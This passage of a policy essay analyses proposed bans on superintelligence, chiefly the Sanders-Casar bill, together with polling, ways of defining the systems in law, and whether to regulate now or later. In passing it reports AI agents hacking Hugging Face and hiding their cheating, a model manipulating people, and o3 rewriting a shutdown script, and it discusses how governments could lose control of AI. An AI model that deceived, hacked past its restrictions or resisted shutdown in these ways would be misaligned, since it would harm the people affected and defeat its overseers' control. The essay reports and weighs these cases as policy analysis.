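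Public buy-in is even harder to define. The United States has no national referendum, so a vote in Congress is the closest equivalent. But Congress can pass a law that most people dislike, and people in other countries, who would face the same risk, would have no say in an American vote.

Because both conditions are vague, disputes over them would probably keep the ban in place. Supporters can defend this because a ban that lasts too long can still be lifted, while losing control of a superintelligence might be irreversible. Opponents can fairly answer that a ban with conditions nobody can meet is permanent, and that supporters should defend it as such.

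### What the polls asked

Along with the Statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Hardin reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because his 95% is everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people who wanted ordinary regulation and people who were unsure. The 64% is better evidence, but the question was easy to agree with, since few people would say companies should build something before it is safe.

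In a British survey, support varied with the wording of the question. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87% supported a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

Two American polls from April 2023 come closer to a direct test because they measured support for a pause on AI development. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favor across several wordings. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found 51% and thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

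| Poll | Sample and date | Subject of the question | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable | 64%, including people who would never allow it |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Developers must prove that AI is safe before release | 87% |
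| YouGov for ControlAI | Same survey | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| YouGov | US adults, April 2023 | Six-month pause on some AI development | 58–61% |
| Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 | Pause on AI research, in more neutral wording | 51% |

Support for stopping was above half on every question, including the most neutral one. But none of the questions mentioned prison terms or delayed cures, which opponents would raise in a campaign. All five results predate the Hugging Face break-in, which may have increased support.

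### How the Sanders-Casar bill would work

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. He announced the plan on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a far milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported.

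The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, combines several measures that could each have been a separate law.

The permanent ban would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence, and deployment would include use inside a company as well as sale to the public, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). It would therefore cover the kind of internal use that a check at release misses. The ban would also cover any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Critics say today's models already have some of these traits.

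According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban would also immediately pause work on other advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

This could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president or Senate that supported the pause could extend it by leaving posts empty, and one that opposed it could end it by rushing through weak rules.

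A cabinet member would lead the department, and a board of experts would advise it. The department would monitor frontier systems from development onward, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as ignoring shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The power to destroy a superintelligence would be useful only if officials found the system while they could still switch it off.

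**Charters and approvals.** After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, much as a national bank needs one to take deposits. It would also need the approvals for plans and releases. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that letting companies follow voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

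**Penalties.** People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to operate.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to build superintelligence. This would avoid the problem that hacking law has with AI agents. But it could also send researchers to prison for misjudging what an experiment would produce, which experts disagree about widely. Fines for reckless conduct, with prison reserved for deliberate violations, would deter most companies while doing less harm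 to honest research.

**Foreign policy.** The department would work with the State Department on international agreements against superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls to hinder its development abroad. The United States would impose its own ban without waiting for other countries to agree.

### Prospects after the November elections

S. 5493 is very unlikely to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

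Trump is still president after the November elections, and he would probably veto a ban, since he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both chambers. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A ban before 2029 would therefore need many Republican votes or for Trump to change his mind.

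Casar seems to have adjusted to this. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, that he thought might attract Republicans. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Mowshowitz notes that the uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

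The skinny bill has better prospects than the full one because it would need no new department and would not pause other advanced AI. Amodei also wants legal limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so part of the industry might support a version of the bill. Bannon's signature on the Statement suggests some support on the right, though he is not a member of Congress.

The full bill may matter more as a campaign platform. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressive Democrats see the ban as a priority for their party's potential 2028 presidential candidates. Sanders told Wu that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". A platform can change what the next president tries to do, but that will be too late if superintelligence arrives before 2029.

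### The British proposals

ControlAI has also drafted a British ban, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons. The bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than by the government. Such bills rarely become law, mainly because the government controls most of Parliament's time.

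The House of Lords has debated superintelligence too, and Browne argued for a ban as he was retiring from it. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Britain set up the world's first AI safety institute, but Browne points out that the institute tests companies' models only with their consent. The government had said in 2024 that it would impose binding requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

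A British ban would have some direct effect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work to California, so most of the benefit would depend on other countries banning it too.

### Objections from people who share the worry

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, signed the 2023 pause letter. In September 2026 he said he could accept a temporary pause but opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone.

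His objection to permanence is strong. If the reason for a ban is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the ban should end when somebody does. Supporters can reply that Congress can repeal any law, so "permanent" means only that the ban has no expiry date. But repeal would need a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature, and some members would hesitate to vote for a technology that might kill everyone. A ban that could be lifted under conditions like those in the 2025 Statement, with a body to judge whether they had been met, would fit the argument better.

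His objection to acting alone depends on what other countries would do. Sanders and Casar would pursue an agreement while the American ban was in force. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse the ban, has emphasized diplomacy more. Three weeks before the bill appeared, he called for Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the competition. His approach is milder than a domestic ban at first but could eventually restrict more developers.

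### Would a ban give governments too much power?

To enforce a ban, a government must find out who is training large models, and it could misuse that knowledge. It could also forbid companies to build a superintelligence while building one itself. The administration's treatment of Anthropic, described above, makes these fears harder to dismiss.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* (from *If Anyone Builds It*) that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that banning one more would not lead to totalitarianism. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor large data centers and leave ordinary computer users alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also want treaties that stop governments themselves from building superintelligence.

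This is convincing for the near future, but less so later. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development. They would prevent this by limiting further improvements to chips and research into AI algorithms. Restricting research into algorithms would intrude on far more people than inspecting data centers, and in the United States it would raise the First Amendment problems that Mark and Scher describe.

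A ban on developing superintelligence should name the Pentagon if it is meant to apply there. Sanders and Casar's summary says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise.

A simple ban would give officials less room for favoritism than an approval law, because they would have no permits to trade for favors. The Sanders-Casar bill loses much of this advantage because it also requires charters and approvals for all other advanced AI. A president who wanted to punish a company could do more by having the new department withhold its charter than by using the ban.

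## Can superintelligence be defined in law?

People can obey a ban on superintelligence only if they know which systems it covers. Legislators could define those systems by the outcome they fear, by general ability compared with people's, by training compute, or by an activity such as recursive self-improvement, and each approach has a different weakness. The Sanders-Casar bill uses outcome, ability and training compute in different places, and Casar has since become interested in defining the systems by activity.

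| What the rule covers | Could a company know in advance? | Easiest way to evade it | Harmless work it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems able to disempower humanity | No, because nobody has a test for this | Avoid looking for the ability | Very little, if courts read it narrowly |
| Systems that match or exceed people | Only roughly, and mostly after training | Leave some abilities weak, or train the model to fail tests | General assistants and research tools |
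| Models above a training compute threshold | Yes, by arithmetic | Train more efficiently, or use more computing after training | Very large models for weather or biology |
| Recursive self-improvement | Mostly, because the company chooses what it does | Have a person approve the AI's decisions without reading them | Ordinary programming with AI |

### The Sanders-Casar definition

An early summary by Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence partly by ability. The definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many fields or tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. It also uses an outcome, the ability to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity".

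The word "match" means this wording would ban human-level AI, or AGI, as well as superintelligence. The bill as introduced seems to set a higher threshold. Stan reports that it covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. But the bill could still ban human-level AI through its separate ban on precursor traits.

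None of these versions specifies whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist. If it means an average adult, some current models may already qualify, since they beat the average adult at translation, programming and university mathematics. On the day Sanders announced his plan, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. A prosecutor using the summary's wording could quote him. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that even in November the best AI agent met a professional's standard on only 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both could be right, since 41% of the projects might be a "broad range" of tasks without being most of them.

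The clause about easy modification prevents a company from evading the definition by leaving out the last improvement and letting its customers add it. It also makes developers responsible for techniques that someone else might invent after a model is released.

Defining superintelligence by outcome comes closer to what supporters of a ban fear, but only a catastrophe would prove that a system could disempower humanity. Without one, a company would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as hacking and persuasion, and even those are hard to measure. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that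 made these assessments.

A definition that depends on whether a company finds a dangerous ability in its model gives the company a reason not to look for one. Congress could instead require developers to prove that a model lacks the ability. That would remove the incentive, but it would also ban any model whose developer could not provide that proof.

The summary's outcome test also covers "undermining the U.S. government". An administration might apply that phrase to a model whose political answers it disliked.

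On television, Casar has defined superintelligence more simply as AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", according to a transcript in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. This is easy to understand, but whether a system meets the definition depends on how carefully people watch it as well as on what it can do. OpenAI did not stop the Hugging Face agents in time because it did not know what they were doing. A mediocre model on a server that people have forgotten might be harder to turn off than a much more capable one in a secure laboratory.

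### The six precursor traits

The bill would also cover AI systems that are not yet superintelligent. It defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. According to Reason, a system would be illegal if it displayed even one of them.

Reason and Roll Call together name five of the six abilities. The sixth is probably the ability to resist being shut down, since Gizmodo reported that Sanders's office listed "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities the bill would outlaw.

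Some of the best evidence on what current models can do comes from people who want a ban. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says Anthropic's Mythos has "nation-state-level hacking ability" and cites a July test in which an Anthropic model manipulated people.

| Precursor trait | Do the models of 2026 have it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Yes, according to the bill's own sponsors |
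| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes; OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face |
| Deceiving humans | Yes; the same agents hid their cheating (Axios), and an Anthropic model manipulated people (Yudkowsky and colleagues) |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Unclear; it depends on how much help counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Unclear; a coding agent can rewrite its instructions and tools, but does not normally change its own weights |
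| Resisting shutdown (probably the sixth trait) | Sometimes, in experiments |

The entry on shutdown is based on tests such as those by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, which found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the script meant to turn it off. The models therefore have at least three of the traits and perhaps all six.

This is the main criticism in Reason, a libertarian magazine. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether METR's recent measurements show AI "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers the capacity to "automate" research, without that qualifier.

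Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because the law already bans people from keeping smallpox virus or unregistered machine guns. Those bans work because few people have a good reason to own either. The traits listed in the bill, however, come from skills that customers pay for. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for the hospital to fix can usually help an attacker exploit them. Even harmless programs can deceive humans. The poker program Pluribus beat professional players in 2019 partly by bluffing.

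The list could also turn the bill's temporary pause into a permanent limit on AI capabilities. After the pause, the new department could charter companies to build advanced AI, but a developer would still have to remove any listed trait from a model to make it legal. It might teach a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but would have much more trouble removing the ability to do AI research, because that ability consists mostly of programming, mathematics and reading scientific papers. Taken literally, the list would keep AI below its 2026 level for as long as the law lasted.

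### Reckless violations and the sponsors' answer

Unclear definitions are more dangerous in a law that punishes recklessness. An engineer who has read METR's findings and keeps improving a model arguably knows there is a serious risk that the model will accelerate AI research. On a strict reading of the law, the engineer could commit a crime without meaning to build anything like a superintelligence.

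US courts strike down criminal laws that give people too little warning of what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences based on crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to decide how much risk was enough. The phrase "could lead to" has a similar weakness, though the list of traits gives more warning than that law did. The bill would be easier to defend if the list were complete and each trait had a threshold. For weapons, the threshold could be enabling someone without scientific training to do what otherwise only an expert could.

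Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". This purpose is clear, but it does not answer Reason's criticism, because none of the known traits concerns whether people have control. A company could supervise a model perfectly and still break the law because the model was good at AI research.

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* has a better reply. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that many laws cover categories that only experts can interpret. The petition adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

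American drug law supports Yampolskiy's point. Since 1986 it has covered chemicals "substantially similar" to listed drugs, so a chemist cannot escape the law by slightly altering a molecule. But in 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew either that the substance was illegal or the features that made it so. Congress could combine a flexible definition of superintelligence with the same knowledge requirement. Researchers who made an honest mistake would then be much safer than under a recklessness standard, while a company that deliberately built a banned system would still face prosecution.

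### What training compute can measure

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments because a company can calculate whether a model will cross it before training starts. For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a little shorter than an average English word. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

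Suppose a company plans to train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be just above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and 12 times the 10^25 threshold for "advanced AI" in the Sanders-Casar bill. It would also be hard to hide, because it would take 50,000 chips about ten weeks if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

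But the company could escape SB 53 by training on 16 trillion tokens instead, which brings the total down to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would probably be only slightly worse. The company could reduce the total much further with a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, like the model in the example, but uses only 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the Sanders-Casar threshold.

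Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a developer could match the example model after two years with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold. Eight months later, the developer would need only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the Sanders-Casar threshold. This could happen sooner if AI speeds up AI research.

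Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning, but sometimes very little is needed. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained an existing open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples. After 26 minutes on 16 chips, it did better on competition mathematics than OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been a leading reasoning model a few months earlier. The extra training would have added almost nothing to the model's total computing.

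Training thresholds don't count the computing used to run a finished model. Models often solve harder problems if they can reason for longer, and companies can run many copies together. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. If 1,200 copies of the example model each produced 100 tokens a second for 30 days, they would use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.5% of the training total. A rule that added this computing to the training total would barely distinguish one copy answering customers' questions from 1,200 copies breaking into another company.

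Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more small companies and universities. Under the bill's summary, a weather model trained with 10^25 operations would also apparently count as advanced AI, even if it could only predict storms. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which models an agency should examine than for deciding which ones are superintelligent.

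### Casar's "Ban RSI" and other rules on activity

Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X in early November, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The ban was the idea behind his "skinny bill". But when an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so a skinny bill would still need a definition.

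Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban building self-improving AI until the federal government has safeguards in place, and violators could face criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a wider package of AI regulation.

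Banning an activity rather than a capability could answer Reason's main objection. The September bill would make a model illegal if it has the capacity to automate AI research, whatever its owner does with it. A ban on automated AI research would still let a bank or hospital use the same model, and would forbid only using it to build a more capable successor. A company would usually know whether it was using a model for that purpose.

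It is hard to decide how much automation is too much. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a ban on any AI contribution to the next model would shut down their normal work. It would also prohibit small improvements that few people worry about. For example, in 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Human engineers still decided what to do with the result.

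At the other extreme, Congress could ban only research in which no person makes any decisions. A company could get around this by having an employee click "approve" on 500 experiments a day. A more practical rule might let AI write code and suggest experiments, but require a named person to review every training run above a certain size before it starts. The company would have to keep records that an inspector could check. A company could still avoid review by splitting one large run into many small ones, so the rule would need to count related runs together.

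Such a rule would depend on inspectors much more than a compute threshold does. Fifty thousand chips use enough electricity for outsiders to notice, but inspectors would have to be inside the building to tell whether someone reviewed an experiment or approved it unread.

### The order that renamed AI

While Congress was considering how to define superintelligence, President Trump applied the term to all AI. His executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies must use it in letters, press statements, websites and reports. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Before signing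 the order, Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

The order changed the name but kept the legal definition of AI, which appears in section 9401 of Title 15 of the US Code. Roughly, it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, published in the Federal Register (2025), uses the same definition.

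The new name should cause little trouble in court, because a bill can define its own terms, but it could cause more in politics. Since the government now calls every AI system "superintelligence", opponents could describe a ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI, and some voters would probably believe them.

The order also gave Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the Code. A new definition could matter more than the name, because other laws and orders use the Code's definition of AI, and changing it could alter what they cover. His draft was due on 28 November, but by early December there was no widely reported proposal. He may have missed the deadline or finished a draft that the White House has not made public. The old definition remained in force, so federal law still had no category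 for AI that outperforms people.

### Which policies need a definition

Most of the proposals don't need a legal definition of superintelligence. A court applying existing law decides who caused harm and whether they took reasonable care. The reporting laws and Anthropic's framework cover developers based on training compute and money. Anthropic's framework then has those developers test for specific dangers, so an evaluator might have to decide whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but not whether it is superintelligent.

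The U.S. Senate's draft bill for a data center moratorium defines its subject as buildings, equipment and other fixed objects such as server racks, without describing AI's abilities. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), defined the data centers it covered by their computing capacity. Inspectors can check physical objects or computing capacity much more easily than a model's intelligence. But the same data center could be used for cancer research or a dangerous training run, so a rule on buildings can't separate the two.

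A rule based on a model's abilities would be easier to follow if companies could ask in advance whether it applied to them. The White House's June 2026 order lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that a company might otherwise underestimate its own model and release it without review. Tax authorities give similar advance rulings to companies unsure how the law applies to a deal. But the government's benchmark is secret, so a company that gets an answer about one model still can't plan its next one around the benchmark.

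The permanent part of the Sanders-Casar ban needs a definition of superintelligence, as would any law based on the 2025 Statement. Supporters could avoid much of the problem by forbidding training above a compute threshold, or AI research without human review, until a regulator was satisfied that people could control the result. This approach is close to Stuart Russell's view of a prohibition as a demand for adequate safety measures. The law would then use the term "superintelligence" only to explain its purpose, so a jury would not have to decide whether a particular machine was superintelligent.

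This approach would make some harmless models wait and would give the regulator a lot of discretion. It would also need regular updates. If Congress set a compute limit in January 2027, then at the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated, developers could by January 2029 stay within it while training models that would have needed eight times the limit when it was set.

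## Should governments act now or wait?

The problem of when to regulate a new technology is much older than AI. If a compute limit goes out of date within two years, people who want to wait can argue that Congress should hold off until it knows what to measure, and those who want to act can answer that by then the models may be too capable for any limit to help.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The dilemma that Amodei cites comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Regulating a technology gets harder with time because companies invest in it and people come to depend on it. By the time a government knows what harm the technology does, change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol followed this pattern. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s. Some doctors objected at once, but there wasn't enough evidence to move regulators until about the 1970s. By then carmakers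 and refiners had designed their products around lead, and the United States did not finish banning leaded petrol in cars until 1996.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, since nobody predicts well enough to get them right the first time. This advice gives limited guidance on superintelligence, because people disagree about what is hard to reverse. Dean Ball thinks early regulation is, while Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the technology is.

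### Ball's case for waiting

In September 2025, after leaving the White House, where he was the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he objects to early rules because they create path dependency. Agencies hire staff to enforce a rule, companies build products to fit it, and whoever benefits from it defends it. If the rule addressed the wrong problem, legislators may find it very hard to start again.

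Ball's main example is open-weight AI. He worries less about rogue machines than about an AI company worth $50 trillion, and he compares the danger to South Korea, where a few dozen families own much of the economy. Models that anyone can run might prevent such concentration. A licensing law written to stop rogue AI could eliminate those models and help create the company Ball fears. He admits that open models might prove a terrible idea. But nobody knows yet, and he thinks that imposing a guess on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on one privately.

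Some of the unknowns are technical. For example, future models may keep learning after release. A test before release would still be informative if they learn by holding more text in working memory, because their weights would stay the same. But if their weights change every day, the model in use will soon differ from the one that was tested. A law written for one kind of model would work badly for the other.

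European experience gives Ball mixed support. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the following year. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so Europe could still correct a proposal that had missed the main problem. The EU's 2009 rule on cookies supports him better. It led to consent banners across the web. The Commission proposed a replacement in 2017, but legislators never agreed on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

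Ball would still have governments act early on well-defined threats, such as the danger that quantum computers will break today's cryptography, and in biosecurity and cybersecurity, where specific technical fixes exist. In 2026, AI models found weaknesses in current cryptography, which supports his view because a replacement was ready. He also supports transparency rules and whistleblower protections because they help in almost any future. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after "reasoning models" impressed him, so waiting in that case meant a delay of about a year.

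He also suggests that rules would stay useful longer if they covered companies that spend more than a set amount on research and development, instead of counting training compute. Companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, which also gives them a reason to overstate it rather than hide it.

All of this assumes that a problem will take shape slowly enough for a government to respond. Ball thinks it will, partly because factories and power grids take decades to rebuild, so even a very capable AI could not take over the physical world overnight. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht proposes postponing specific superintelligence policy until human-level AI is in wide use, when people would have a better idea of what comes next and politicians would be more willing to listen. Until then, Leicht wants governments to prepare for job losses, keep access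 to AI from becoming too unequal between countries, and hire people who understand it. Leicht similarly expects years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, and concedes that the argument does not work for anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so some years from now. Under the restraints he considers, governments would ban training above a compute limit, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Rival countries would inspect one another. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make these restraints impossible or much more difficult, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

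| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute, or more capability from running models for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips too scattered to find; new chips too hard to track; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; public dependence on AI; a world with more AI powers or a war between them |
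| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to admit inspectors; lack of a credible threat against violators |

Chips are the easiest part to track. Most AI computing power is now in fairly few large data centers, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smugglers and ordinary sellers are spreading chips to more owners and countries. Governments could probably still find most of the computing power, but the system might fail if enough chips for one large training run went unregistered.

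More efficient training makes small collections of chips more dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips to train today, it would take about 6.3 years at the low rate, or 1.7 years at the high rate, before 50 chips could train it equally fast. Both rates are consistent with governments having limited time to act, but a government would plan very differently for one than for the other.

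A finished model is much harder to control than a training run. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. No one has a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Barnett concludes that governments have to stop such a model before anyone trains it.

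Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any system that can substantially help to develop a more dangerous one. He assumes that no existing model qualifies, so his plan would let everybody keep using current AI. The evidence from Anthropic in November 2026, discussed below, makes that assumption doubtful. If a current model does qualify, part of the window for action has already closed, and his plan would need to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

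For now, he recommends much milder measures than the regime he wants to keep possible. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report on their models' abilities, and talk to China. These measures would help with the hardware problems, most of which he rates as difficult to reverse. Only limits on research could slow improvements in algorithms, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse, so the milder measures would do little there. They would gain some time, but perhaps not much at the high rate of progress.

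Barnett's proposal may also have greater downsides than he expects. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. That would make the chips easy to count, but it would also give a few very large companies more control over who can build AI, which is close to the lock-in Ball warns about.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. This is sensible advice for measures that impose little burden but a poor guide to more burdensome ones, because it would have applied just as well in 2023 and will apply in any later year.

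### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation can show what the disagreement depends on. Let the possible harm be 100 units, and let p be the chance that it arrives before a later rule could take effect. If the harm would come after that, assume that the later rule deals with it equally well whatever the government does today. A light rule, such as a reporting law, costs 1 and prevents 10% of the harm. A heavy rule, such as a broad pause, costs 15 and prevents 40%. Compared with doing nothing now, the rules are worth:

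Light rule: 10p − 1

Heavy rule: 40p − 15

The light rule is better than no rule if p is above 0.1. The heavy rule is better than no rule if p is above 0.375, and better than the light rule if p is above about 0.47. At p = 0.2, the light rule is worth 1 and the heavy rule loses 7. At p = 0.6, the light rule is worth 5 and the heavy rule is worth 9.

These numbers are invented, and changing one at a time moves the results a long way.

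| Assumption changed | Heavy rule beats no rule above | Heavy rule beats light rule above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.47 |
| Light rule prevents 20% of the harm | 0.375 | 0.70 |
| Heavy rule prevents 25% of the harm | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Heavy rule costs 30 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Harm is 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Ball in effect argues that the heavy rule costs far more than 15, because a bad one would be hard to remove. If it costs 30, almost no value of p justifies choosing it over the light rule. People who fear extinction would instead raise the estimate of the harm. If the harm is 1,000, a 5% chance is enough to justify the heavy rule. Two people who agree on when superintelligence will arrive could therefore still want opposite policies, because they disagree about the cost of the rule or the size of the harm.

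The model also leaves out what governments learn by starting small. *Radical Optionality*, the essay by Winter and Bullock discussed earlier, gives this as its main reason for light rules. Suppose p is 0.5, and the staff and information that come with a light rule would let Congress act quickly enough later to reduce p to 0.4. Expected harm would fall from 50 to 36, so the light rule would be worth 13 after its cost. A heavy rule that prepared the government equally well would be worth 11. Without this effect, the heavy rule would be slightly better, worth 5 compared with 4 for the light rule.

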